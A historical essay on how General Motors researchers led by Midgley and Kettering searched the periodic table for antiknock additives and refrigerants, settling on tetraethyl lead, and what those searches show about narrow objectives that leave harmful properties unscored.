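# The chemical searches that found tetraethyl lead and chlorofluorocarbons, and what they show about narrow objectives

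## Engine knock, refrigerants and how a chemical search is scored

In the 1920s, a small group of researchers working for General Motors chose two synthetic compounds, tetraethyl lead and dichlorodifluoromethane, each after a deliberate search through families of chemicals. Tetraethyl lead (TEL), Pb(C2H5)4, is an antiknock agent. A few grams in a gallon of gasoline stop engine knock, a combustion fault that limited engine power. Dichlorodifluoromethane, CCl2F2, usually called R-12 or by the trade name Freon, was the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine only) sold as a refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator. Thomas Midgley Jr. led the laboratory work on both compounds, and Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, set him both problems.

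Tetraethyl lead and CFCs both met the requirements set for them. When Ohio State University gave Midgley an honorary degree in 1944, its citation, reprinted in Kettering's *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*, predicted that posterity would acknowledge the permanent value of his work. Scientists later found lead from car exhausts in children's blood, and found that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Much of the reason the searches ended so badly is what the researchers measured and what they left out, so this section starts with what an engine needs from its fuel and what a refrigerator needs from its fluid.

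### Knock and the compression ratio

A gasoline engine draws fuel vapor and air into a cylinder, and a piston squeezes the mixture before a spark plug lights it. The compression ratio, r, is the volume of the cylinder with the piston at the bottom of its stroke divided by the volume left when the piston is at the top. Squeezing harder pays. In the Otto cycle, the textbook idealization of such an engine, the share of the fuel's heat that turns into work is

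η = 1 − 1/r^(γ−1)

where γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. A ratio of 4 gives 43 percent and a ratio of 7 gives 54 percent, or roughly a quarter more work from the same fuel. Real engines fall well short of both figures, but the direction holds, and a designer can take the gain as power or as mileage.

Knock limits how far an engine can compress its fuel mixture. In normal combustion, a flame spreads smoothly from the spark plug across the chamber. The burning gas expands and compresses the unburned mixture ahead of it, heating it. If that mixture gets hot enough before the flame arrives, it ignites nearly all at once and the pressure jumps, which the driver hears as a ping. Invention & Technology's *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences* lists the other symptoms: overheating, jerky motion, sluggish response and, in time, engine damage. These problems get worse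 on hills, under acceleration and, above all, as compression rises.

In 1916 nobody knew what caused engine knock. Many drivers blamed the battery ignition that had come in with Kettering's electric self-starter, which gave him a personal reason to investigate. He also had a commercial reason. His company sold the Delco-Light, a small generator for farmhouses, and he wanted it to run on kerosene because insurers and local ordinances restricted the storage of gasoline at home, but the engine knocked on kerosene. Kettering told Midgley, who was newly hired, to investigate by fitting an old manograph (an instrument that records the pressure inside a cylinder) to a Delco-Light engine. Kettering recalled that the traces showed an abrupt rise in pressure after the spark, which was evidence against the common belief that knock came from preignition, the mixture catching fire before the spark. Midgley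 later replaced part of a cylinder with quartz and photographed the combustion through it, using a homemade camera with a tomato can for a film drum.

During the First World War, knock limited the power of the Liberty aircraft engine. After the war, the concern was oil supply. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, reports that geologists expected US oil to last only another 20 or 30 years. Refiners were meanwhile turning a larger share of each barrel into gasoline, which made the gasoline less volatile and the knocking worse. One response was to build low-compression engines that would tolerate bad fuel. Kettering told the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1919 that this was a mistake, since such engines would only burn through the poor fuel faster. He wanted better fuel, which would allow higher compression and so more miles per gallon. A quiet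 engine on a test bench therefore represented more power, better fuel economy and a longer-lasting oil supply.

### The refrigeration cycle

A household refrigerator moves heat from a cold cabinet into a warmer room by making a fluid boil and condense over and over. The basic machine has four parts, and the fluid passes through them in order:

1. In the evaporator, a coil inside the cabinet, the liquid boils at low pressure and takes up heat.
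2. The compressor squeezes the vapor, which raises its pressure and makes it hotter than the room.
3. In the condenser, a coil outside the cabinet, the hot vapor gives up its heat to the room and turns back into liquid.
4. The expansion device, a narrow valve or tube, lets the pressure drop. The liquid cools sharply and returns to the evaporator.

The cycle works because a fluid's boiling point depends on its pressure. Almost any fluid could work at the right pressures, but for many fluids those pressures are impractical. Water boils at 100 °C under normal atmospheric pressure, and to make it boil at 5 °C the evaporator has to be kept below a hundredth of an atmosphere. At that pressure, air leaks in through the joints, and the vapor is so thin that the compressor must be enormous to move much heat. Nitrogen is too volatile. It boils at −196 °C under atmospheric pressure, and no pressure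 will condense it at room temperature.

A workable fluid boils somewhere between these extremes, and McLinden and Huber (2020), in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, give the range that General Motors' researchers set themselves as 0 to −40 °C. A fluid at the warm end runs with a slight vacuum in the evaporator, and one at the cold end needs about 15 atmospheres to condense on a hot day. The limits are a compromise, and carbon dioxide, which falls well outside them, is a good refrigerant if the builder accepts very high pressures. Among fluids that work, the less volatile ones tended to be more efficient in simulations of the ideal cycle that McLinden and Huber describe, but they moved less heat for each volume of vapor compressed.

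By the 1920s several fluids passed this thermodynamic test. The first household refrigerators ran on sulfur dioxide, methyl formate, ammonia or methyl chloride. All four cooled well, but a leak could poison the family or start a fire.

### The people and the companies

Kettering had run an inventions department at National Cash Register before he founded the Dayton Engineering Laboratories Company, or Delco, in Ohio. Midgley joined him there in 1916, aged 27. He had trained as a mechanical engineer at Cornell, and his only formal chemistry was two survey courses. Kettering counted this in his favor because he prized what he called "intelligent ignorance", the ability to think without preconceptions. T. A. Boyd, a research chemist, worked with Midgley on fuels. Albert Henne and Robert McNary joined the refrigerant work later. Die Kälte's *Siebzig Jahre Sicherheit, Teil 2*, a German trade history,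 describes Henne as a Belgian chemist of 27.

Much of the familiar story comes from these same men. Kettering wrote the memoir of Midgley for the National Academy of Sciences, and Boyd wrote a biography of Kettering. According to Kovarik, the laboratory notebooks are not in any public archive. He worked from about eighty boxes of papers, mostly Midgley's, that became available only in 1991. The participants are good witnesses to what they tried and when, but they had reasons to give a neater account of why they passed over the alternatives.

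Kettering's laboratory became General Motors' research division in 1919. The same year, General Motors took over Frigidaire, a refrigerator maker that General Motors' founder, William Durant, had bought when it was a small Detroit firm. Frigidaire lost $2.5 million in 1921, when it made only 365 of the roughly 5,000 refrigerators built in the country. General Motors stood to gain from a refrigerant that people would trust in their kitchens, because it could make Frigidaire's business more successful.

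Du Pont, the chemical manufacturer, owned a large share of General Motors. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1957), described a 23 percent interest bought in 1917–1919, and the trial judge, La Buy (1954), in *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours and Company*, found 23.96 percent in 1920. Accounts of the tetraethyl lead affair give higher figures, either a third or 38 percent. Pierre du Pont also chaired General Motors' board. Before the purchase, the Du Pont company's treasurer told his colleagues that the stake would undoubtedly bring in General Motors' paint, varnish and imitation-leather business. La Buy nonetheless judged the purchase essentially an investment, and the Supreme Court overruled him on that point.

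After meeting Kettering, the patent attorney F. A. Howard wrote to the chairman of Standard Oil of New Jersey that an oil producer with exclusive rights to an antiknock fuel could "absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". In August 1924 Standard and General Motors set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell TEL. Kettering was its president, Midgley was its vice president and general manager, and du Pont was the main manufacturer. Du Pont and General Motors later formed another joint company, Kinetic Chemicals, to make the new refrigerants. Both searches had the same research chief and much the same owners, who went on to sell the chemicals they found.

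### Candidate set, score, constraint, unscored property

Suppose an office manager needs a printer and looks only in her usual supplier's catalog. The printers in it are her *candidate set*, the options she is able and willing to consider, so she will miss any better printer sold elsewhere. She crosses out any that cost over $200 or print on only one side. Each of these limits is a *constraint*, a condition that rules out a candidate however good it is otherwise. She ranks the rest by pages per minute, which is the *score*, and buys the fastest. Six months later, the office has spent more on ink than on the printer. The price of ink is an *unscored property*, one that affects the outcome she cares about but that she didn't use to rank printers or rule them out.

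In symbols, she picks the x in the candidate set C with the highest score s(x) among those that pass every constraint. The choice's value to the office is some function V(s(x), u(x)), where u is the price of ink, but her rule does not include u.

The printer really is fast, and nobody cheated in scoring it. She could have caught the problem with a slightly more careful search, because ink prices were a few pages on in the same catalog. If the manufacturer had instead gone bankrupt the next spring and stopped making cartridges, that would have hurt the office just as much, but she couldn't have learned about it from the catalog. The two cases look identical in the formula but call for different remedies.

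The antiknock search relied on a score. Researchers added a compound to the fuel of a test engine and measured how much the knock fell and how little of the compound was needed. Objections such as smell, corrosion and cost tended to come up only after a candidate had done well. For the refrigerant, researchers set the conditions first. In *Twice in a Lifetime*, one of his radio talks, Kettering recalled a written set of ideal specifications, nearly all of them constraints: the gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and it should not be expensive.

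A desirable property can also become a requirement. In 1922 a seller advertised propane as the "odorless safety refrigerant". Propane is flammable, but so were the other common refrigerants, and propane at least was not very toxic. Low flammability was then desirable but not required. McLinden and Huber point out that safety codes made such properties mandatory once nonflammable refrigerants of low toxicity were on the market.

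A recent refrigerant search by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement laboratory where McLinden and Huber work, shows all the parts of a chemical search on a large scale. The researchers started with the more than 60 million chemical structures in the PubChem database and kept the 184,000 that had 18 atoms or fewer and were built only from eight elements. Limits on critical temperature (above which a vapor cannot condense) and on warming effect cut these to 138. The team then simulated each one in a refrigeration cycle and scored it on efficiency and on heat moved per volume. After further cuts for instability, toxicity and poor performance, the final list had 29 fluids, including two that were added back later. Toxicity was the hardest property to screen. Unlike boiling point and efficiency, it can't easily be estimated for thousands of molecules. Attempts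 to automate the screen failed, so the researchers went through the data by hand, which was feasible only because so few candidates remained.

### What the periodic table offers a searcher

Midgley had no database, and a laboratory that makes and tests one compound a day would need about 500 years to test 184,000 compounds. He needed a way to guess which ones were worth making. He had picked up a fondness for the periodic table from his chemistry teacher at prep school, and Kettering says Midgley carried a copy everywhere in his research years.

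The periodic table arranges the elements by atomic number, in rows that break so that elements with similar outer electrons fall in the same column. Those electrons govern how an atom bonds, so the elements in a column form similar compounds and react in similar ways. Testing one element therefore helps predict how others in its column will behave. Properties also tend to change steadily along a column or row, so two or three results can suggest the direction in which a property increases.

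Both searches used the table this way. For knock, results from several columns suggested that heavier elements worked better. Carbon's column runs carbon, silicon, germanium, tin, lead, so a good result with tin suggested trying lead, the next element down. For refrigerants, Midgley's group first used the table to rule elements out. Metals form compounds that don't evaporate readily, the noble gases boil at far too low a temperature, and other elements form mostly unstable or toxic compounds. That left eight elements: carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. The group also noticed that flammability and toxicity tended to fall toward the top right of the table, where fluorine is.

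Such forecasts can fail. Chlorine and fluorine are neighbors in one column of the periodic table, yet sodium chloride is table salt and sodium fluoride is a poison once sold for killing cockroaches. A chemist still has to make the compound and test it. The forecast also covers only the property that somebody has measured along the column. Because Midgley charted knock, he could predict from his chart that lead would reduce knock more than tin, but not what lead would do after it left the exhaust pipe.

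## The search for an antiknock additive, 1916 to 1921

Midgley worked from a chart for only the last eight months of the antiknock search. For more than four years before that, he and his colleagues ran a small engine on kerosene mixed with whatever they could buy, borrow or make, and found two promising kinds of additive. The fullest account of those years is *The Early History of Ethyl Gasoline* (Boyd, 1943), an internal General Motors history. Boyd had joined the fuel work in June 1918 and wrote mostly from the laboratory's records, so he can sometimes correct the stories his colleagues told later.

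### Iodine and the red dye

By mid-November 1916, Midgley had pressure traces showing that the knock came after the spark, but he did not know why kerosene knocked so much worse than gasoline. The most obvious difference was that kerosene evaporates less readily, so he and Kettering supposed that some of it stayed in the cylinder as tiny droplets while the rest burned. When the piston began to descend and the pressure eased, the droplets would all vaporize and burn at once. If so, a dark dye might cure the knock, because darker droplets would absorb more radiant heat and evaporate sooner. They got the idea of coloring the fuel red from the trailing arbutus, a plant with red-backed leaves that blooms before the snow has gone.

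Midgley went to the chemical laboratory for an oil-soluble dye. The laboratory had none, but Fred Chase, a chemist there, took down a bottle of iodine and said it would probably color the kerosene. It did, and the knock stopped. Boyd dates this to 2 December 1916 but cautions that the date comes from a chart Midgley drew up around 1922, and that some later dates on the chart do not quite match the records.

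Midgley then got real oil-soluble dyes from a paint company, but however deeply red he colored the kerosene, the engine knocked as before. Ethyl iodide, which contains iodine but is colorless, stopped the knock. In Kettering's memoir of Midgley, this result follows almost immediately, but the earliest record that Boyd cites is from 9 April 1918, sixteen months after the iodine test. On that date the organic chemist A. R. Albright noted that a small percentage of ethyl iodide greatly reduced the knock.

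Tests with dyes had already disproved the color theory, but the ethyl iodide result showed that iodine still reduced knock when it was part of a different molecule. Chemists could therefore test an element by attaching it to a carrier that dissolves well in fuel. The later work on selenium, tellurium, tin and lead all relied on this method. Iodine itself was too expensive and too corrosive to sell.

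The war then took most of the group's time. They spent much of 1918 making cyclohexane for a synthetic aviation fuel, and tested additives only now and then. They still learned something about knock by comparing fuels. Diethyl ether and butyl alcohol contain the same atoms, C4H10O, in different arrangements. Ether evaporates far more readily, so according to the droplet theory it should have knocked less. But ether knocked badly in the engine, while butyl alcohol ran well. The group concluded that the structure of a fuel's molecules affected knock much more than its volatility did.

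### The test engine and the antiknock value

In 1917 the laboratory moved into a rented house at 127 North Ludlow Street in Dayton. The engines stood in the kitchen, and the chemists worked in the dining room and the butler's pantry. For most tests they used a one-cylinder Delco-Light engine, the farm-lighting engine that had prompted the inquiry. They ran it on kerosene because kerosene knocks more readily than gasoline and, according to a draft company history (Ethyl Corporation, 1951), gave steadier results than some gasolines.

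To test a compound, the operator mixed it into the kerosene, started the engine and listened for knock. The chemists used Midgley's optical indicator, which projected a trace of the cylinder pressure onto a glass screen, only for special cases. The compound had to dissolve in kerosene or be a liquid that the operator could feed in separately. The chemists tried many solids, but these clogged the inlet passages and left deposits on the valves. The need for solubility in oil therefore constrained the search from the beginning, and it led the chemists to attach metals to carbon-based groups such as ethyl, which make metals soluble in oil.

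Judging knock by ear produced mistakes. In January 1918 Albright tested diphenylamine and noted no antiknock effect. It is about one and a half times as strong as aniline, the compound that rescued the search a year later, and Boyd could not explain how Albright had missed it. Albright also got conflicting results from fine suspensions of metals in kerosene. In March 1918 he recorded that copper and nickel reduced knock, but in April he recorded that copper, nickel, cadmium and tin made no appreciable difference. In January 1919 Boyd tested what he took to be an antimony compound and recorded no effect, although antimony compounds later turned out to be stronger than aniline. He had made only 1.5 cubic centimeters of it and was not sure what it was. Wrongly rejecting a compound is a serious error in a search that runs through many compounds quickly, because nobody has much reason to retest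 one that failed.

To get a number, the chemists matched fuels. They prepared kerosene with a known percentage of aniline, then adjusted the amount of the new compound until both mixtures knocked equally. The antiknock value relative to aniline is then

value = (percentage of aniline) ÷ (percentage of the new compound), at equal knock.

A compound that does at 0.5 percent what aniline does at 2 percent has a value of 4.

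In August 1921 Midgley and Boyd stopped judging knock by ear and began using a better instrument, the bouncing pin. They adapted it from a device that someone outside the company had designed only to detect knock. A steel pin rested on a diaphragm, and the cylinder pressure pushed on the other side. Smooth combustion hardly moved the pin, but the sudden pressure of a knock threw it upward and closed an electrical contact. *Methods of Measuring Detonation in Engines* (Midgley and Boyd, 1922) describes how they added up the bounces. The current passed through a cell of sulfuric acid and distilled water and released gas, so the volume of gas collected in a given time measured the knock. They also wanted a reference fuel that other laboratories could reproduce, which ruled out ordinary gasoline. They chose hexane, a single hydrocarbon, and added diethyl selenide to reduce knock or isopropyl nitrite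 to increase it.

### Trial and error, and aniline

The group returned to additives in mid-December 1918. Nobody yet had the information to devise a better method, so they used what Boyd calls "cut and try", which he compares to Edison's method. The first two mixtures, one of rosin and one of oleic acid, had no effect. Water, which the operator fed in separately, suppressed knock fairly well. Hydrogen peroxide made the engine knock at every stroke, an early sign that an additive could also worsen knock.

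By late January 1919 the laboratory's managers were close to giving up. F. O. Clements, its technical director, wrote that Midgley had clung to the idea of a "pill" for knock with very little encouragement from anyone else. Boyd understood that Midgley had two more weeks to find something. The staff began testing whatever was on the shelves, and on the second day, 30 January, they found that aniline, an oily liquid used in making dyes, worked. Kovarik credits the test to Midgley. But Boyd, who reproduces the notebook page, writes that he himself first ran it alone and then repeated it in front of three colleagues, and that Midgley saw it the next day.

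The chemists had kept aniline in the building for weeks to analyze hydrocarbons, and they knew that it dissolved in kerosene, but nobody had thought to try it in the engine.

With 3.5 percent of aniline, kerosene knocked no more than the ordinary gasoline of the time. At the price du Pont quoted that autumn, 1.25 cents for each percent in a gallon, the aniline would have added about 4.4 cents to the cost of a gallon. The mixture also began to separate near 35 °F, and the exhaust stank. Midgley designed an injector that would add aniline only at or near full throttle, which the laboratory estimated would cut aniline consumption to a tenth. But he wrote to du Pont that he did not think humanity, "even to doubling of fuel economy, will put up with this smell". An Army pilot who added xylidine, a relative of aniline, to his fuel in February 1920 reported that the engine "ran like a sewing machine"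 on a flight to 36,020 feet.

The chemists tried to make an ethyl compound of lead as early as mid-February 1919, two weeks after the aniline test. They fused lead with sodium, heated the alloy with ethyl bromide, and extracted the residue with ether, but got no ethyl lead. Boyd thought they would almost certainly have made some if they had used ethyl iodide instead, with some water present. They did not try again. The man who made the alloy had let a thermocouple slip into the melt and ruined it, which put another department's furnace out of action. That department did not want him back. At the time, no one had a particular reason to expect much of lead.

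Instead the group worked through aniline's relatives. In the summer of 1919 Boyd collected or synthesized a series of derivatives with different chemical groups attached to the nitrogen atom or the carbon ring. When he charted their antiknock values, he found a regular pattern. Cecil Boord, a chemist at Ohio State University, supplied about 50 samples in July and more than 20 in September. The only samples in the second batch with a considerable effect were again relatives of aniline.

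In December 1919 the search largely stopped. Gasoline storage was full, refiners were selling lower grades without serious complaints of knock, and the laboratory decided that additives for low-grade fuel were "not very urgent". The fuel section instead spent months trying to spray heavy fuels more finely. Its work on aniline continued into early 1921 but produced nothing that people would buy.

### Selenium, tellurium and the pegboard

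The next discovery began in the spring of 1921 when, according to Kovarik, Kettering happened on a newspaper article about selenium and asked Midgley to try it. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Hitting the Books*, Kettering had learned of selenium oxychloride, which the chemist Victor Lehner had synthesized at that university. The compound suppressed knock very well but was highly corrosive. Kovarik dates the discovery to 6 April, the Ethyl Corporation draft to 11 April. By the company's account, the group found two days after the selenium test that diethyl telluride was about 20 times as effective as aniline, but it smelled strongly of garlic. The men stopped noticing the smell on one another, but their families and friends would not come within six feet of them.

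Selenium and tellurium are neighbors in one column of the periodic table. Iodine is one column to the right, and nitrogen, which aniline contains and benzene does not, is at the top of the column to the left. Antiknock agents had now been found using elements from three adjacent columns, and Midgley began to suspect that the effect depended on an element's position in the table.

Robert E. Wilson, who directed a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had drawn up an arrangement of the elements based on the Lewis–Langmuir theory of chemical bonding. Midgley pasted part of it onto a pegboard, with 20 elements in four columns headed by carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. As the chemists tested each element, he marked its antiknock value at its place on the board.

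To compare elements fairly, the group had to keep the rest of the molecule much the same, because it also affects knock. Nitrogen suppresses knock in aniline but promotes it in isopropyl nitrite, and even ethylamine, which is more closely related to aniline, is much weaker. The Ethyl Corporation draft records that the group therefore kept to ethyl, amyl (a chain of five carbon atoms) and phenyl (a ring of six) compounds. The group could then reasonably attribute a difference between two ethyl compounds to the elements.

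The table below shows the four columns with the results the participants reported. The bromine, oxygen and nitrite results come from a trade journal's account of a paper Midgley and Boyd gave in September 1922, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Eliminating the “Knock” in the Automobile Engine*. Kettering's memoir also lists phosphorus, arsenic and antimony as knock suppressors.

| Carbon column | Nitrogen column | Oxygen column | Fluorine column |
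|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Nitrogen: suppresses or promotes, depending on the compound | Oxygen: promotes | Fluorine |
| Silicon | Phosphorus: suppresses | Sulfur | Chlorine |
| Germanium | Arsenic: suppresses | Selenium: suppresses | Bromine: promotes |
| Tin: suppresses | Antimony: suppresses | Tellurium: suppresses strongly | Iodine: suppresses |
| Lead: ? | Bismuth | Polonium | (undiscovered in 1921) |

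The antiknock effect seems to increase down a column of the periodic table. In the oxygen column, oxygen promotes knock, selenium suppresses it, and tellurium, one place below selenium, suppresses it strongly. In the fluorine column, bromine promotes knock and iodine, just below it, suppresses it. Tin is in the same row as tellurium and iodine, and tetraethyl tin also suppresses knock. Lead is one place below tin, so tetraethyl lead, which has the same four ethyl groups, should suppress knock better than tetraethyl tin. But with only two or three points in a column, Midgley could not predict whether lead would be twice as good as tin or thirty times as good.

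The rule also does not hold across the whole periodic table. By September 1922 the group had found that nickel carbonyl, a compound of a metal lighter than selenium, was an excellent antiknock agent. Midgley and Boyd then made the same kind of forecast as before: the corresponding compound of platinum, which is in nickel's column, would probably be even better. But platinum does not form a similar carbonyl that is stable at room temperature.

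### Tetraethyl tin and tetraethyl lead

The decisive series of tests ran from 25 August to 7 December 1921. By 28 October the chemists had tested tetraethyl tin, which suppressed knock very well but made the fuel ignite before the spark. Midgley was visiting his father in Massachusetts, and the laboratory telegraphed him the results every day. Lead was now the obvious next test, and Midgley told the staff to make its ethyl compound.

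It is harder to say how far Midgley had expected this. Kovarik writes that preliminary tests already pointed to lead by August. But according to the Ethyl Corporation draft, tin was the first element in the carbon column to be tested, and Midgley seems to have noted on his chart from around 1922 that tetraethyl tin was an antiknock "contrary to expectations". If tin surprised him in October, he can hardly have been confident about lead in August. The company's public relations department wrote the draft and warned in the preface that parts of it might be inaccurate. Midgley's note is better evidence, since he wrote it within about a year of the tests and had no reason to make his own prediction look weaker.

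The discovery of tetraethyl lead's antiknock effect is usually dated to 9 December 1921. In Kovarik's account, the chemists delivered a small sample that morning. According to the company draft, Boyd and another chemist, Carroll Hochwalt, made the first run on 8 December, while Midgley was in New York, and the whole group repeated it the next day. All the accounts agree that the knock vanished, and the men danced around the laboratory.

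They had started with 1 percent of tetraethyl lead in kerosene, intending to compare it with kerosene containing 1 and 2 percent of aniline. The lead mixture was far too quiet to match with either. They diluted it again and again, and at one-fortieth of 1 percent it finally fell between the two. The bouncing pin gave the match as 1.3 percent aniline, so the value relative to aniline is

1.3 ÷ 0.025 = 52.

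One-fortieth of 1 percent is less than 1 cubic centimeter in a gallon. If the effect is roughly proportional to the dose, about 2.5 cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead per gallon could replace the 3.5 percent of aniline, about 132 cubic centimeters per gallon, that made kerosene as good as gasoline. A given volume of tetraethyl lead contains about half as many molecules as the same volume of aniline, so tetraethyl lead is more than 100 times as effective per molecule.

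Boyd and the Ethyl Corporation draft give figures for the other additives that show how much more effective lead was. Where they give only a match between two mixtures, the value here comes from the division above.

| Additive | Comparison with aniline | Value (aniline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | One-third as much water as kerosene matched 3.5% aniline | about 0.1 |
| Ethylamine | 10% did less than 3.5% aniline | under 0.35 |
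| Aniline | Reference | 1 |
| Toluidine | About equal | about 1 |
| Diphenylamine | About one and a half times as effective | about 1.5 |
| Iodine | 1 gram matched 2 cubic centimeters | about 2, by weight |
| Diethyl telluride | About 20 times as effective | about 20 |
| Tetraethyl lead | 0.025% matched 1.3% | about 50, by volume |

These values are rough because the staff measured them years apart, some by ear and some with the bouncing pin, and neither source says whether the figures for diphenylamine and the telluride are by weight or by volume. The iodine row also contradicts the company draft's claim that aniline was superior to iodine. Aniline was weaker gram for gram, but cheaper. In the 1922 trade-journal account, tetraethyl lead is about 1,500 times as powerful as benzene, one of the fuels that had to make up a large share of the tank to be useful against knock. Tetraethyl lead suppressed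 far more knock per unit of additive than anything else the laboratory had measured, and no plausible measurement error would change the order at the top.

### How tetraethyl lead suppresses knock

Midgley's group found the additive without understanding how it worked. Midgley held that knock was a detonation wave, a pressure wave that moves rapidly through the burning gas and draws energy from the breakup of fuel molecules. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Holroyd (1929) recorded that one group of researchers had abandoned this theory the year before. Holroyd also recorded that in 1926 H. L. Callendar had blamed tiny drops of fuel in the cylinder, an idea similar to the one that had led Midgley to look for a red dye. Photographs of combustion later showed that part of the charge ignites by itself, and by 1943 Boyd accepted that Midgley's theory needed changing.

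According to the present explanation, the fuel in the unburned mixture ahead of the flame begins to react slowly with oxygen as the mixture heats up. The reactions produce radicals, fragments of molecules with an unpaired electron, which react with other molecules to form more radicals. Some steps turn one radical into two or more, so the process accelerates until the gas ignites by itself and the engine knocks.

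Tetraethyl lead interrupts this buildup. Its lead-carbon bonds are weak, so the molecule breaks apart in the hot cylinder before the mixture ignites. The lead combines with oxygen to form a fog of fine lead oxide particles. Radicals that hit a particle react on its surface and become stable molecules, which can't continue the chain. This delays self-ignition, so the flame from the spark plug burns through the mixture first. A tiny dose is enough because a single particle can remove many radicals, and each radical removed early would have produced many more. Most chemists agree that lead oxide is the active substance, but they have argued over how much of the effect comes from the solid particles and how much from lead oxide vapor.

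The oxide also left a grayish-yellow deposit in the cylinders, so the group looked for a second additive to carry the lead away. Carbon tetrachloride worked by turning the oxide into lead chloride, and a bromine compound worked better. With enough bromine in the fuel, the lead formed a vapor that went out through the exhaust pipe, which kept the engine clean and released the lead into the air.

### How many compounds, and how systematic

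There is no reliable count of the compounds the group tested. In his wartime radio talk *Thomas Midgley, Jr*, Kettering spoke of adding "thousands of things to gasoline". Kovarik collected the more exact claims. An Ethyl sales manager told the *New York Times* in 1925 that the number was 2,400, and two years later a company pamphlet put it at 33,000. A biographer of Kettering quoted Midgley as saying 14,991. An Ethyl official gave 144 in a chemical encyclopedia in 1980, and Boyd wrote "too much" beside a figure of 143 in a company manuscript.

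Some of these people were probably counting different things. The 1951 draft reports 143 antiknock agents besides tetraethyl lead, and 31 substances that made knock worse. Adding tetraethyl lead gives 144, presumably the encyclopedia's number. That counts only the compounds that suppressed knock. The group also tested plenty that did nothing, including many of the roughly 70 samples Boord brought in 1919, so the total was probably well above 144. Kovarik suggests that 14,991 could be a fair count of engine runs, and that Boyd had only the final series in mind, which covered 16 elements and 24 test compounds. This last figure matters most for understanding the method, because it means the successful part of the search was small.

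Historians and chemists have described that method in opposite ways. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called the discovery a beautiful piece of "pure, or at least deliberately planned, research". Carl Bosch, the German industrial chemist, was less impressed. When Kettering visited him in 1924, Bosch said that such a method might work in America, but that he could never get his own men to do it that way. The remark is known because Kettering repeated it in court almost thirty years later, and he may have embellished it. Hughes also wrote that Kettering and Midgley tried every possible element in an "Edisonian style". LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a chemistry teaching text, takes a middle position, calling the work a planned series of experiments without a true hypothesis.

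That last description is fair for the earlier years but too harsh for the autumn of 1921. By then Midgley's group supposed that an element's antiknock strength depends on its place in the periodic table. The idea could have been wrong, and they tested it on a compound whose antiknock effect nobody had measured. The search also sped up. The group took about 26 months to get from iodine to aniline and another 26 to get from aniline to selenium, but only eight more to reach lead. Part of the reason is that they had spent much of the earlier time on aviation fuel and on spraying heavy fuels, and by late 1921 they also had the bouncing pin.

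Midgley gave his own account in 1937, more than fifteen years after the discovery, in an address called "From the Periodic Table to Production". According to Kettering's summary, Midgley called the search a fox hunt and said that the periodic table had guided only its later, successful phase. He was accepting the Perkin Medal, a prize for applied chemistry, and had a second success with the table to report. Such an occasion encourages a speaker to find one guiding idea in his career, but Midgley's limited claim fits the laboratory records that Boyd used.

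The title omits how close the group came to finding lead without the table. Someone had headed the January 1919 notebook page on which Boyd recorded the aniline result "Tests of Elements as Knock Suppressors". The group already planned to go through the elements, and it reached lead two weeks later. If the chemists had used ethyl iodide that February, they would probably have found tetraethyl lead by trial and error almost three years earlier than they did. In 1921 the pegboard gave them a good reason to try again to make a compound that they had already failed to make once.

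## What the antiknock search rewarded, and why alcohol and benzene lost

Nobody at the Dayton laboratory seems to have written down a rule for choosing an antiknock agent, but the group's decisions fit a simple one. The chemists ranked compounds by how much knock a given amount suppressed:

score = knock suppressed ÷ quantity added

Only then did they weigh cost, smell, corrosion and harm to the engine.

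| Candidate | Objection | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine | Cost, corrosion | Dropped it |
| Aniline | Smell of the exhaust | Designed an injector to use less of it, then dropped it |
| Selenium oxychloride | Corrosion | Went on to other selenium compounds and tellurium |
| Diethyl telluride | Smell | Dropped it |
| Tetraethyl tin | Made the fuel ignite before the spark | Went on to lead |
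| Tetraethyl lead | Deposits, burned valve seats, fouled spark plugs | Added chlorine and bromine compounds |

The group treated its objections to lead as problems to solve rather than as strict constraints. In 1922 TEL was hard to make and broke down in sunlight. Kovarik describes how particles of lead burned holes in exhaust systems and valve seats, and how lead oxide caked the spark plugs until the engine stopped after a few thousand miles. A firm rule against engine damage would have eliminated TEL. Midgley instead proposed light-tight containers, harder alloys and a chemical that would bind the lead. Kettering wrote that the group needed about three more years of research to solve these problems. The group persisted with lead partly because chemists could do something about deposits, whereas nobody knew how to remove tellurium's smell. But lead's enormous antiknock score also gave them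 a reason to keep trying. Ethyl Corporation's account of the search doesn't mention anyone dropping a candidate because it was poisonous.

The score was also a proxy objective. Kettering wanted more miles per gallon, and stopping knock only made that possible. In February 1922, while TEL was still secret, the laboratory announced that a tellurium compound could double gasoline mileage. Several hundred people wrote in, many of them from small delivery companies, and Midgley had to explain that the saving required an engine with twice the compression. In an ordinary engine, the compound would only eliminate the knock.

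### Bromine, the repair that lead needed

Bromine removes the lead as lead bromide, which has two bromine atoms per lead atom, so a gram of TEL needs about half a gram of bromine. Too little bromine or chlorine lets lead oxide and lead sulfate build up in the engine, and too much corrodes engine parts.

The group took some time to settle the recipe. According to the company draft, the first Ethyl gasoline, which went on sale in Dayton on 2 February 1923, contained a related compound, lead triethylbromide, with a little carbon tetrachloride. Later that month Midgley telegraphed Boyd from Miami Beach and suggested 3 cubic centimeters of TEL and 2 of carbon tetrachloride per gallon. He wanted to drop the bromide to make production quicker and cheaper. The staff ran a test car on the new mixture for 8,500 miles, and the mixture suppressed knock better than the old one. But bromine later returned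 to the recipe as ethylene dibromide. *Antiknock compounds* (Wilson, 1931), a Standard Oil of Indiana patent, describes mixtures of TEL and an ethylene bromide compound as already known.

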